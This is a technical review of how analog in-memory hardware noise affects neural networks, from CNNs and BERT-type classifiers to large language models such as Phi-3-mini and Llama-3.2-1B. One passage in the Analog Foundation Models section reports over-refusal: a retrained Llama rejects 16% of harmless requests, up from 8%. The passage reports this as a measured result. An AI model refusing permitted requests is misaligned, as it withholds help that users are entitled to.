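The simulation uses simple bell-shaped noise partly because detailed physical models are slow. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*. During training, they use a detailed noise model to calculate the network's outputs but leave it out when they calculate how to change the weights. Compared with standard noise-aware training, this improved image classification by up to 5.3%, made training 2.2 times as fast and used up to 37.9% less memory.

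A second limit is that BERT needs separate weights for each task, and rewriting analog cells takes time and energy. Li (2026) leaves the analog weights fixed and trains small additional modules outside the arrays, which adapt the network to the hardware and to each new task.

Retraining also works better for some designs than for others. In the family of small image classifiers that Bessalah and colleagues simulated, 80.19% exceeded 80% accuracy on analog hardware after retraining. The most reliable ones had resisted the noise even before retraining.

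### Raising one flaw at a time

To find out which of the chip's flaws do the most harm, the group increased one flaw at a time until the matrix-product error rose from 15% to 20%, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured how much accuracy the retrained networks lost. If errors are independent, their squares add up, so the flaw under test must add an error of √(20² − 15²), or about 13%.

The networks lost the most accuracy from flaws at the inputs and outputs of the arrays: coarser converters, more output noise, and output converters that respond in an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Flaws in the weights did much less damage when they caused the same amount of error in the matrix products. Weight errors that stay fixed after programming were slightly worse than fast read noise, which changes with every multiplication. Convolutional networks were the most sensitive, and recurrent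 networks, especially the word predictor, were the least.

One reason for the ranking is that the output errors caused by inaccurate weights shrink when the inputs shrink, while output noise doesn't. The test array receives strong inputs, and its typical output is about 3.2 on a scale from −10 to 10. Output noise that adds an error of 13% there has a standard deviation of about 0.42. If a real layer has activations a tenth as large as the test inputs, its typical output is 0.32, which is smaller than the noise. A 13% error from the weights would still be 13% of the output. Two flaws that cause equal errors in the test array can therefore cause very different errors inside a network.

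The retraining may also have contributed, because most of the networks were trained with weight errors several times larger than the chip's, but with output noise only at its normal level.

The ranking also doesn't show that output noise is the main problem on the simulated chip. Output noise normally has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the test increased it more than tenfold. By the estimates for this array, the programming error and slow read noise would have to grow by only about 40% to have the same effect on the matrix-product error. The ranking can help a designer choose between a little more output noise and a little more weight noise, but deciding what to fix first requires knowing how much each flaw can grow before it causes trouble.

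### How much worse each flaw could get

The group calculated tolerance thresholds by increasing one flaw step by step and noting the value at which chance-corrected accuracy had fallen to 99% of the retrained network's accuracy on the standard simulated chip. Because the baseline is not the software accuracy, a network that has already lost 2.8% relative to software may lose another 1% before it reaches its threshold.

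ResNet-18 reached the threshold when the total PCM noise was only 1.2 times its normal level, while the word predictor tolerated 3.3 times the normal level. Today's PCM cells are therefore barely good enough for the large image classifiers, even though weight errors ranked as the milder kind of flaw.

The networks tolerate more error in other parts of the chip. Reducing the input converters from 8 bits to 6 would save energy and time, with little effect on any of the networks. The fast read noise could be up to three times as strong. The group estimates that the voltage drop along the wires could be perhaps three times as large. The simulation suggested ten times, but it underestimates the drop for small inputs.

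Why recurrent networks tolerate so much noise remains an open question, which Rasch and colleagues leave to future work. Their comparison can't answer it because the recurrent networks also have fewer layers than the image classifiers and perform different tasks. Digital first and last layers can't explain the difference, since the ImageNet networks, not the recurrent ones, had this advantage. The task also matters, since among the convolutional networks, the small ones for CIFAR images were more robust than those for ImageNet.

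### Protecting only the most sensitive layers

Better cells or several cells per weight would help the ImageNet networks, but using them in every layer is expensive. The group had already ranked the layers by sensitivity by raising PCM noise to 15 times its normal level in one layer at a time, so they could protect the most sensitive layers first and stop once the network reached 99%.

ResNet-18 needed protection for 6.4% of its parameters (7% in the preprint), ResNet-50 for 2% and DenseNet-121 for 11.3%, which is between half a million and a million weights in each network. Within the most sensitive layers, protecting half of the columns was enough. The preprint had reported that DenseNet-121 needed protection for more than 60% of the network.

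The protected layers had no programming error, drift or slow read noise, but kept their fast read noise, output noise and converter rounding. These remaining errors lowered WideResNet-50's accuracy by about 2% even with every layer protected.

### ALBERT and the answer that is usually right

After direct mapping, ALBERT's chance-corrected accuracy was 66.8% at one hour. Its error rate suggests that it had lost more of its ability than the one-third this figure implies.

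The task was MRPC, in which a network decides whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. MRPC is part of *GLUE*, a collection of language tasks, and 68% of its pairs are equivalent (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). The validation set has 408 pairs, according to Hugging Face, which hosts the data. Neither source gives the exact split for that set, but 279 equivalent pairs and 129 others would fit. With this split, a network that always answers "equivalent" would be wrong 31.62% of the time.

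In the preprint, Rasch and colleagues report an error of 31.50% for ALBERT after an hour and exactly 31.62% after a year. The published errors are 32.00% after an hour, 31.25% after a day and 31.50% after a year, and they were identical in all 24 repetitions. Each repetition has different random errors in the weights, so a network that still responded to the sentences would hardly get the same score every time. (The published values correspond to 128, 125 and 126 mistakes in 400 pairs. ALBERT trained in batches of 10, so the test may have left out the last, incomplete batch.)

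ALBERT probably gave the same answer to nearly every pair. This is an inference from the error rates, because the group doesn't report the individual answers.

The high score comes from the value used for guessing. Solving the formula for e_chance gives about 66%, although a coin toss is wrong only 50% of the time and a constant answer only 31.6%. How the group arrived at 66% is unclear. The choice makes a large difference:

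| Error assumed for guessing | ALBERT, 1 hour | BERT, 1 hour | BERT, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66%, implied by the published scores | 66.8% | 83.9% | 73.9% |
| 50%, a coin toss | 51.5% | 76.6% | 62.1% |
| 31.6%, always "equivalent" | −2.3% | 51.4% | 21.2% |

If the constant answer is the baseline, ALBERT loses all of its advantage and BERT loses about half within an hour. With this baseline, the average loss across the eleven networks after direct mapping would be about 20% instead of 11.3%.

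The stress test and the tolerance thresholds also used only MRPC for the transformers. If both used the same 66%, a complete collapse would appear as a loss of about a third, and the transformers would be roughly three times as sensitive as their scores suggest. This doesn't affect the finding that recurrent networks are more robust than convolutional ones, but it weakens any claim about where transformers rank between the two.

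The retrained results depend much less on the baseline. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists the score from always giving the same answer on each of the eight tasks, and these scores give an average error of about 60%. With that baseline, retrained ALBERT scores 97.6% at one hour instead of 97.8%, and BERT stays at 99.8%. Mackin, Rasch and colleagues later ran ALBERT on a real PCM chip, where its average accuracy was 1.8% below software, a loss similar to the simulated one.

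### What the different measures show

Researchers can make such a collapse visible by reporting the score of a constant answer next to the network's own. A second measure may not reveal it. Because MRPC is unbalanced, its users often report the F1 score, which combines the share of "equivalent" answers that are right with the share of equivalent pairs that the network finds. Always answering "equivalent" finds every such pair and has an F1 score of about 81%. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) averages accuracy and F1, which gives the constant answer 75%. The Matthews correlation, which Wang and colleagues use for another unbalanced task, runs from −1 to 1 and gives any constant answer 0.

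The next table compares the measures used in experiments on analog noise.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or error rate | How often the network is right | How often a guess or a constant answer would be right |
| Top-5 accuracy | Whether the right class is among the five best guesses | The right class slipping from first to fifth place |
| F1 score | How well the network finds one class | A network that always answers with that class |
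| Matthews correlation | Whether the answers depend on the input at all | How many answers are wrong |
| Normalized accuracy | The share of the software accuracy that remains | Correct guesses, and a low accuracy in software |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | The share of the advantage over guessing that remains | A collapse, if the error assumed for guessing is too high |
| 99% iso-accuracy target | Whether a network comes close to its software version | A large relative increase in mistakes for very accurate networks |
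| Average over single noisy layers | How sensitive individual layers are | Errors that build up when all layers are noisy, especially in deep networks |
| Average over noise levels | Robustness over a whole range of noise | The accuracy at the noise level of a particular chip |
| Midpoint noise level | The noise at which half of the advantage over guessing is gone | The noise at which the loss begins |
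| Area relative to specialized networks | How well one network copes with changing noise | The accuracy itself |
| Matrix-product error | The precision of an array, whatever the network | The kind of flaw, and whether any answers change |
| Tolerance threshold | How much worse a single flaw could get | The effect of several flaws getting worse together |
| Average over simulated chips | The accuracy to expect from a typical chip | Individual chips that do much worse |

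## BERT-type text classifiers with noise in their attention layers

Noise in the attention layers of a transformer such as BERT can change which words contribute to the result, an error that cannot occur in convolutional networks.

### How attention works

A transformer splits a text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this list by three weight matrices, called projections, to give each token a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i measures how well the key of j matches the query of i:

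sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of each list. Softmax then turns the scores for token i into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The output for token i is the average of all the tokens' values, weighted by aᵢⱼ. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", a large attention weight between "it" and "dog" would add information about the dog to the representation of "it".

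Each layer does this several times in parallel with different projections, and each copy is called a head. BERT-base has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer of 12 heads. An output projection combines the heads' results, and two large fully connected layers complete the block.

The table shows how changes in three scores affect the attention weights.

| Case | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
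| Exact | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| First score 0.3 lower, second 0.3 higher | 1.7, 1.3, 0 | 54.0%, 36.2%, 9.9% |
| All scores 0.3 higher | 2.3, 1.3, 0.3 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Queries and keys both 10% too small | 1.62, 0.81, 0 | 60.9%, 27.1%, 12.0% |
| Exact, wider gaps | 8, 4, 0 | 98.2%, 1.8%, 0.03% |
| Wider gaps, first score 0.3 lower, second 0.3 higher | 7.7, 4.3, 0 | 96.7%, 3.2%, 0.04% |

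Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so an error that all the scores share has no effect. Errors of 0.3 in opposite directions change the first weight by 12.5 percentage points when the scores are close, but by only 1.5 when one score is much higher than the rest. Drift shrinks both the queries and the keys, which reduces the scores twice and makes the attention weights more equal unless the chip corrects for it.

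An error of 0.3 in the attention scores is realistic for analog hardware. On the PCM chip that Rasch and colleagues simulated, a matrix product has an error of about 15%. If the queries and keys each have an independent error of this size, the scores have an error of about 21%, or 0.27 for scores of typical size 1.3, as in the first row.

### Where noise enters an attention layer

The projections are ordinary weight matrices, so a crossbar can store them. The scores and weighted averages are harder to compute in analog memory because both of the matrices being multiplied change with every text. Spoon, Tsai and colleagues therefore assigned them to digital circuits in *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (2021), as Rasch and colleagues later did.

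Other designs write the keys and values into memory cells during inference, which adds a new programming error for every input. *ClipFormer* (2024) reduces the effect by clipping the keys and values before writing them. When write noise was high, clipping raised accuracy by about 5 to 13% in image transformers that had already been trained with noise.

In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) found that the query, key and value projections were the most sensitive to noise. Softmax may explain this for the queries and keys, since when scores are close, small errors can redirect attention. It doesn't explain the sensitivity of the value projection, whose errors reach the output without passing through softmax.

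The ranking may differ in other transformers. In *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, Lammie (2026) found that the output projection of the first attention layer was by far the most sensitive in GPT-2, a text-generating model. The query, key and value projections were moderately sensitive throughout.

### Does preserving attention preserve accuracy?

In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far noise moves the attention weights in a small image transformer with 12 blocks. For each head, they compared the average attention that each part of the image received with and without noise. The difference was small in the first eight blocks and rose sharply in the last four, and some heads changed much more than others. Across noise settings, the average change had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy loss.

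Stronger noise increases both the change in attention and the loss, so their correlation doesn't show that the change caused the loss. Training experiments provide better evidence. The group trained the transformer to keep its attention weights close to those of a noise-free copy, and tested it on CIFAR-100. In the table, the noise level is relative to each memory cell's own conductance.

| Training | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise | 20% noise |
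|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 86.3% | 64.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Noise | 85.0% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noise, matching attention | 87.2% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| Noise, matching attention and final answers | 87.6% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 70.1% |
| Noise, matching attention only, without correct labels | 86.2% | 78.7% | 54.8% | 12.9% |

Matching the attention of the noise-free copy improved on ordinary noise training by 7.2 points at the highest noise level. Matching its internal features instead gave no improvement. Attention therefore seems a useful training target, but the last row shows that matching it is not enough by itself.

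A network also does not need the original attention pattern to give the right answer. Yao and colleagues looked at images that the networks in the second and fourth rows both classified correctly at 20% noise. The network without attention matching had moved much further from the original pattern, yet it was more confident on 89% of these images.

Matching attention in all the blocks made training 83% slower than ordinary noise training. Matching only the last four blocks reduced the slowdown to 41% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. It also worked better than matching the first four or the middle four, which is consistent with the measurements of where attention changes most.

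### BERT on simulated phase-change memory

Spoon and colleagues tested whether BERT-base could tolerate the errors that Joshi and colleagues had measured in PCM cells. They fine-tuned the pretrained model separately for each of eight GLUE language tasks, with simulated noise on the weights. The simulated chip had one pair of cells per weight, 8-bit input converters and 10-bit output converters.

On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, accuracy fell quickly without noise training or drift correction. A single correction factor per array slowed the decline considerably, but only noise training brought accuracy back to the software level after a simulated month. Across all eight tasks, the average score after a month was 1.29% below the software baseline. The largest drop was about 4% on MNLI, in which the network decides whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Halving the programming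 and read noise reduced the average loss to 0.6%.

These figures may be slightly optimistic because the group trained five models for each task, kept the best one, and reported scores on the validation data, as the test answers were not public. Still, the later retraining method of Rasch and colleagues did even better. In their preprint, BERT's average error on eight GLUE tasks rose from 17.5% to 18.0% after a simulated year.

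Spoon and colleagues also tested how precisely the digital circuits have to compute attention. They rounded the numbers in the two attention multiplications to 6 bits, kept softmax at full precision, and let the network adapt to the rounding during training. On the four tasks with the most data, the rounding did not significantly change accuracy after a month. They estimated that 6-bit arithmetic would use 91% less energy per multiply-add than the usual 16-bit format. The saving matters more for long texts, because the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of the text's length.

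### Small digital adapters

Digital adapters let a chip switch between tasks without rewriting its analog cells. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, train two small digital matrices, A and B, for each fixed analog matrix W, so the layer computes

output = XW + XAB

where X is the list of inputs for each token. If W has 512 rows and 128 columns, it contains 65,536 weights. With a rank of 8, A has 512 rows and 8 columns, and B has 8 rows and 128 columns, for a total of only 5,120 weights. During training, W has simulated hardware errors, but only A and B change. The adapters don't correct the errors of an individual chip. They adjust the network so that it tolerates typical errors.

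The group tested the method on MobileBERT, a compact version of BERT with 25 million parameters. In the SQuAD task, the network marks the answer to a question in a passage of text. The F1 score measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | Digital | After 1 day | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights retrained | 90.0 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
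| Adapters only | 89.2 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 85.4 |

The adapters contain only 1.6 million weights but performed almost as well as full retraining. Placing them only on the query, key and value projections reduced the number of weights to 0.2 million but gave lower scores, so adapting these projections alone is not enough, even if they are the most sensitive.

Because the adapters are digital, developers can also replace them after the analog weights have been written to the chip. Reducing the converters from 8 to 6 bits lowered the F1 score after ten years from 85.4 to 60.8. New adapters raised it to 74.2 without any change to the analog weights.

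Larger models lost less accuracy over time. In the ten years after the weights were written, the F1 score fell by 3.7 points for MobileBERT, 0.6 for BERT-base and 0.5 for BERT-large. MobileBERT also has unusually narrow layers, so the number of weights may not be the only reason for the difference.

All the GLUE tasks used the same analog weights, but each had its own set of adapters. Li and colleagues report an average score of 78.8 for the digital baseline, 78.8 just after the analog weights were written, and 76.9 after ten years. Two tasks had large losses that the average doesn't show.

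| Task | Digital baseline | Just after writing | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.8 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 70.2 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 66.2 | 52.9 | 53.4 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA, Matthews correlation) | 50.5 | 46.0 | 37.3 |
| Reported average | 78.8 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Average without QQP | 79.9 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

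Noise is very unlikely to have improved QQP by nearly 17 points. GLUE scores this task by both accuracy and F1, so the baseline and the analog results probably use different measures. Without QQP, the average falls by about 2 points at first and 4 after ten years. Other baselines may not be fully comparable either, since the score on a sentence similarity task rose by 3 points.

RTE has two possible answers, so a score of 53% is little better than chance. The score was this low from the start and did not fall further as the cells aged. The adapters may have failed to learn the task, which has only about 2,500 training examples, but noise could also explain the low score, and the two causes are hard to separate without a digital test of the same adapters. CoLA's score declined steadily, which looks more like damage from drift.

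### Are transformers more fragile than convolutional networks?

Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, concluded that convolutional networks are much more resilient to noise than transformers such as BERT. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on MRPC, then added random noise with 5% of the input's norm to the input of one layer and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. The relative error shrank quickly in the lower layers but fluctuated in the higher ones, especially layers 14 to 20.

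For comparison, they reproduced a graph from earlier work by Arora and colleagues on VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise in that experiment was twice as large, at 10% of the input, but its effect shrank rapidly from layer to layer.

Rasch and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that convolutional networks were harder to retrain for analog hardware than transformers. But the two studies tested very different conditions.

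| | Hua and colleagues | Rasch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where noise enters | Input of one layer | Weights, inputs and outputs of every analog array |
| Size of the noise | 5% of the layer's input for RoBERTa, 10% for VGG-19 | About 15% of a test array's output, based on PCM measurements |
| Training for noise | None before the test | Tests with and without retraining |
| Result measured | Change in later layers' outputs | Errors on the task |

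Retraining alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because BERT could do well without it. In the preprint, Rasch and colleagues clipped the weights before direct mapping, and BERT kept 97.3% of its advantage over guessing after an hour. The six convolutional networks kept between 70.7% and 93.0%, and ALBERT kept only 67.8%. The published version omitted the clipping, and BERT's lead disappeared. After retraining, BERT reached 99.8%, above all the ImageNet networks, but ALBERT reached only 97.8%, within their range, and the convolutional WideResNet-16 scored higher than either transformer. The evidence that transformers are more robust therefore comes mainly from BERT.

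The measurements of Hua and colleagues don't show how many answers noise would change, because a large shift in a layer's output is harmless if the right class still has the highest score. VGG-19 has no shortcut connections, whereas every RoBERTa block adds its input to its output, passing earlier noise along. A ResNet, which has shortcut connections too, would have been a better comparison for testing whether attention itself makes a network fragile.

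Hua and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with more stable layers tended to be more accurate on ordinary inputs. They added a training penalty on the squared difference between each layer's outputs with and without noise. For BERT-large on RTE, this raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 73.3%, while adding noise without the penalty gave only 70.6%. These tests had no noise during inference, so they support using the method to learn from few examples but don't yet show that it protects against noise in analog hardware.

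## Large language models under analog noise

Unlike BERT, which processes a text once and gives one answer, a large language model runs again for every token it writes. Each time, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token and adds it to the text it processes next. This is called autoregressive generation. If noise leads the model to select a wrong token, it generates all later tokens from text that contains the mistake.

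If noise causes a harmful error in one token out of 1,000, a one-token answer is correct 99.9% of the time, but a 200-token answer is free of such errors only 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). If the error rate is one in 100, the figures are 99% and 13%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. In practice, many wrong tokens, such as synonyms, are harmless, but a serious mistake can make further mistakes more likely.

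### Perplexity

Many studies measure the damage by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts an existing text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the actual token i, based on the tokens before it. If three tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better. Perplexities are hard to compare between models with different vocabularies, so the increase over the same model without noise is more informative than the value itself.

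Noise can affect perplexity and task accuracy differently. If the probability of the right token falls from 90% to 60%, perplexity rises, but the model still ranks that token first. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 41% and 40%, a tiny error can swap their order while hardly changing perplexity.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how errors accumulate as a model generates text, because the model predicts each token from the original text, not from its own output. Multiple-choice tests scored only by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers don't measure this either. Measuring it requires a test in which the model writes its answer.

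### Analog Foundation Models

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) applied noise-aware training to two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They simulated a chip that stores the weight matrices in analog memory, computes attention and activation functions digitally, and has 8-bit input and output converters.

Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so the group had each model generate its own. Given only a start-of-text marker, the models wrote 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount used to train them originally. A copy of each model then learned to match the original's probabilities for each next token, with the simulated hardware errors switched on. In a smaller test with public web text, training on the text alone gave an average accuracy 8 points lower than training on the probabilities.

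The simulated errors were Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2% of the largest weight in each column for Phi-3-mini and 3% for Llama. The group also clipped each column's weights after every update. When searching for the best noise level, they clipped at three standard deviations of the column's weights, so noise at 2% of the largest weight was about 6% of that standard deviation. Stronger training noise made Phi-3-mini more robust but lowered its noise-free accuracy too much.

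Language models have a few very large activations, and clipping them early hindered training. The group therefore started with wide input ranges of 15 to 18 standard deviations and let training narrow them after about 500 steps. The ranges stay fixed during inference because recalculating them for every token would add considerable overhead on an analog chip.

For the main experiments, the simulation used programming errors measured on IBM's 64-core PCM chip. The table gives average accuracies on nine tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. LLM-QAT and SpinQuant prepare models for digital chips with 4-bit weights. LLM-QAT retrains the model with rounding, while SpinQuant rotates the model's activations to remove outliers and then rounds the weights.

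| Version | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, PCM noise | Llama, no noise | Llama, PCM noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 70.0% | 62.0% | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Analog foundation model | 68.4% | 66.2% | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| LLM-QAT, fixed input ranges | 65.7% | 60.6% | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| SpinQuant, fixed input ranges | 63.3% | 28.7% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| SpinQuant, ranges set for each token | 67.6% | 43.7% | 42.4% | 33.0% |

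The retrained models with noise were slightly more accurate than LLM-QAT without noise, and the group bases its claim that they perform comparably to 4-bit digital models on this result. SpinQuant, on digital hardware that can adjust its input ranges for each token, was more accurate than the retrained models by 1.3 points for Phi-3-mini and 1.5 for Llama. The original models were tested under easier conditions than the retrained ones, because their simulation included only the weight errors and not the converters.

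The averages also understate Llama's loss, because guessing or always giving the same answer already scores 22% to 62% on most of these tests. This baseline averages about 28% across all nine tests, counting a third for the test with three possible written answers. With noise, the retrained Phi-3-mini keeps about 91% of the original model's advantage over the baseline, while the retrained Llama keeps only about 74%. Without retraining, they keep 81% and 45%.

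#### Does writing an answer make noise worse?

In percentage points, the original models lost the most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which a model writes out its reasoning. Phi-3-mini fell from 79.9% to 58.5% and Llama from 45.8% to 22.6%. These drops don't show that errors build up in the text and make written answers more fragile, because guessing helps on multiple-choice tests but not on GSM8K. After correction for chance, Phi-3-mini kept 73% of its accuracy on GSM8K, 74% on medical exam questions and 67% on yes/no questions, neither of which required it to write. Llama kept 49% on GSM8K and 45% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

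Generating several answers can recover some accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the retrained Llama with noise solved 14.7% with one attempt. With 256 attempts and a second model picking the best, it solved 39.1%. The original model without noise improved from 25.9% to 46.6%, so the gap shrank from 11.1 to 7.5 points. Programming errors are the same in every attempt on a chip, so repeated attempts don't average them out. The gain comes from random token sampling, which also helps the noise-free model.

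#### What the retraining achieved

For Phi-3-mini, training with clipping but no random noise raised the average accuracy under PCM noise by 2.5 points over the original, and adding random noise during training raised it by another 0.5. Büchel and colleagues conclude that clipping matters more than the added noise. The 2.5 points also include the effect of learning from the original model under converter limits, so clipping may not account for the whole gain, but it clearly helps because it makes better use of the conductance range. For Llama, retraining roughly halved the noise power relative to the signal in an average layer.

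Retraining helped more as the noise increased. When the group doubled the PCM errors, the original Phi-3-mini scored 33.6%, close to guessing, and the retrained version scored 58.1%. Drift remained a problem for both. After a simulated year, the retrained model answered 33.7% of the medical questions correctly and the original 29.3%. The original answered 52.9% correctly without noise, and guessing would give about 22%.

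The group also tested whether noise affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% without noise and 73% with it, although the result varied considerably between simulated chips. The retrained version refused 81.5% without noise and 80.7% with it. The retrained Llama refused more harmful requests than the original, but without noise it also refused 16% of harmless ones, up from 8%.

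Training Phi-3-mini took 230 hours on 96 older Nvidia V100 GPUs, or about 22,000 GPU-hours. A developer has to do this only once per model, but the compute required rises with model size, and the group called for methods that need no retraining.

### Rescaling and rotation

One way to avoid retraining is to rescale the inputs and weights without changing the exact result. Suppose an output is 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, where 0.1 and 0.5 are the weights. Dividing the first input by 4 and multiplying its weight by 4 gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1, which is still 2.5. The largest input is now 5 instead of 20, so the input converter can represent the small input more precisely. Dividing by 20 would make both inputs equal to 1, but it would raise the first weight to 2. The second weight would then use only a quarter of the conductance range, so noise would affect it more.

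Hou, Tsai and colleagues (2025) developed NORA, a rescaling method for language models on analog hardware. It leaves all weight matrices in analog memory and needs no training. According to Karfakis and Gupta, NORA requires separate settings for every column and input ranges that change during inference, both of which need extra circuits, and it doesn't address drift.

Karfakis and Gupta designed their own method for simpler arrays with one weight scale, one fixed input range and one output range each. It rewrites a layer as

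Wx = Rₒᵀ (Rₒ W Rᵢᵀ) (Rᵢ (x − μ)) + Wμ

Here μ is the average input, measured beforehand on sample data. The fixed part of the result, Wμ, is calculated once and added digitally, so it bypasses the noisy array. Rₒ and Rᵢ are rotations, which preserve a vector's length but spread large values over many entries. The array stores the rotated weights, and a digital circuit rotates the inputs and reverses the output rotation.

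A rotation of four outputs can use the matrix

½ × [1, 1, 1, −1; 1, 1, −1, 1; 1, −1, 1, 1; −1, 1, 1, 1]

The matrix turns the outputs 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, −4. Halving the largest value lets the output converter use smaller steps. With blocks of 256 outputs, a single large value would shrink by a factor of 16. If every output has an error of 1, the matrix leaves those errors unchanged. A more common choice, with only plus signs in its first row, would combine the four errors into one error of 2. This difference matters for arrays whose columns all share a noisy reference current.

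A large matrix occupies several arrays, each with its own converters. The two researchers rotate the inputs of each array separately, because rotating across arrays would spread one large input into all of them and increase the rounding errors.

In simulations of resistive RAM with 6-bit output converters, one day after the weights were written, the 14-billion-weight model Phi-4 scored 27.0% unmodified and 72.2% with the method, compared with 74.4% without noise. The method adds less than 1% to the total number of operations. With one setting per array, it came within 1.6 points of NORA, which used its more resource-intensive settings. With settings for each column, it outperformed NORA.

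Smaller models benefited less. The next table compares the method with full retraining under the PCM noise used by Büchel and colleagues. The results are averages over four multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Original, no noise | Original, noise | Rotation and centering, noise | Retrained, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82.1% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.2% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% |

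For Phi-3-mini, the method recovers 60% of the lost accuracy without training, while retraining recovers 74%. For Llama, the figures are 46% and 66%. The tests were scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so they don't measure how well the method works when a model writes long answers.

### Keeping sensitive parts digital

Some designs split a language model between analog and digital hardware. They also need no retraining, but the weights that stay digital must still move between memory and processor.

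#### Experts in a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large fully connected layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Such models can have so many weights that retraining them with noise is impractical. The method in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) keeps two groups of weights digital.

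One group is the parts that process every token: the attention layers, any experts that all tokens share, and the final layer that selects the next token. They typically hold only 5 to 6% of the weights but do a larger share of the computation. In a model that uses a sixth of its weights for each token, they would account for about a third of the weights in use.

The other group consists of the experts most sensitive to programming errors. The researchers calculate the norm of each neuron's weight vector, take the largest norm in each of an expert's matrices, and multiply these values to score the expert. They keep the highest-scoring experts digital, and developers can adjust the share kept digital to suit the quality of the chip.

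The researchers argue that experts for frequent tokens develop larger weights during training. Programming errors grow with the largest weight in a column, so these experts add larger errors to the model's output. For a simplified model with one layer of experts and two classes, they prove that protecting these experts lets the others tolerate more noise, by a factor proportional to (1 − α)/α, where α is the share of texts whose class depends on the rarer of two relevant tokens. If α is 10%, this ratio is 9. The proof ignores converter errors and doesn't give an exact factor for real models.

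Simulations of the method on OLMoE, with 7 billion weights, and DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion, used programming errors fitted to IBM's 64-core chip. Choosing experts by the method's score preserved accuracy better than earlier ways of ranking them.

#### The first and latest tokens in the attention cache

Language models keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and in analog memory each new entry introduces new programming errors. In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated such a cache with noise based on measurements of hundreds of chips. The noise raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 10.6 to 21.5.

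Most of the damage came from the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and models learn to put the surplus on the first token. An error in its key can therefore disturb attention at every later position. Recent tokens matter because they carry the immediate context. Noise in the middle of the text had almost no effect. (Karfakis and Gupta also keep the opening token digital, because its unusually large activations would widen the input ranges.)

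The group kept digital copies of the first 8 tokens and the latest 120. Across nine language models, this lowered the average perplexity under noise from 33.9 to 11.95, compared with 11.06 without noise. Without these copies, noise tripled the average perplexity but only doubled Qwen3-8B's, so some of the other models' perplexities must have risen much more.

The protected part does not grow with the text, so in a text of 8,000 tokens it is 1.6% of the cache. When tokens leave the protected window, the chip collects them in a digital buffer and writes them to analog memory in batches. Batching raised the share of rows in use during writing from 23% to 91%. The method doesn't protect against errors in the analog weights that produce the keys and values.

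#### Switching during inference

A chip can also use either analog or digital computation at each step. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) describes a controller that makes this choice based on the noise level, the length of the text, the model's uncertainty about the next token and the size of its activations. In simulation, it reduced the estimated use of computing resources by 45% compared with 16-bit digital inference and raised perplexity by about 8.2%. The simulation used simple Gaussian noise that was not fitted to a real chip.

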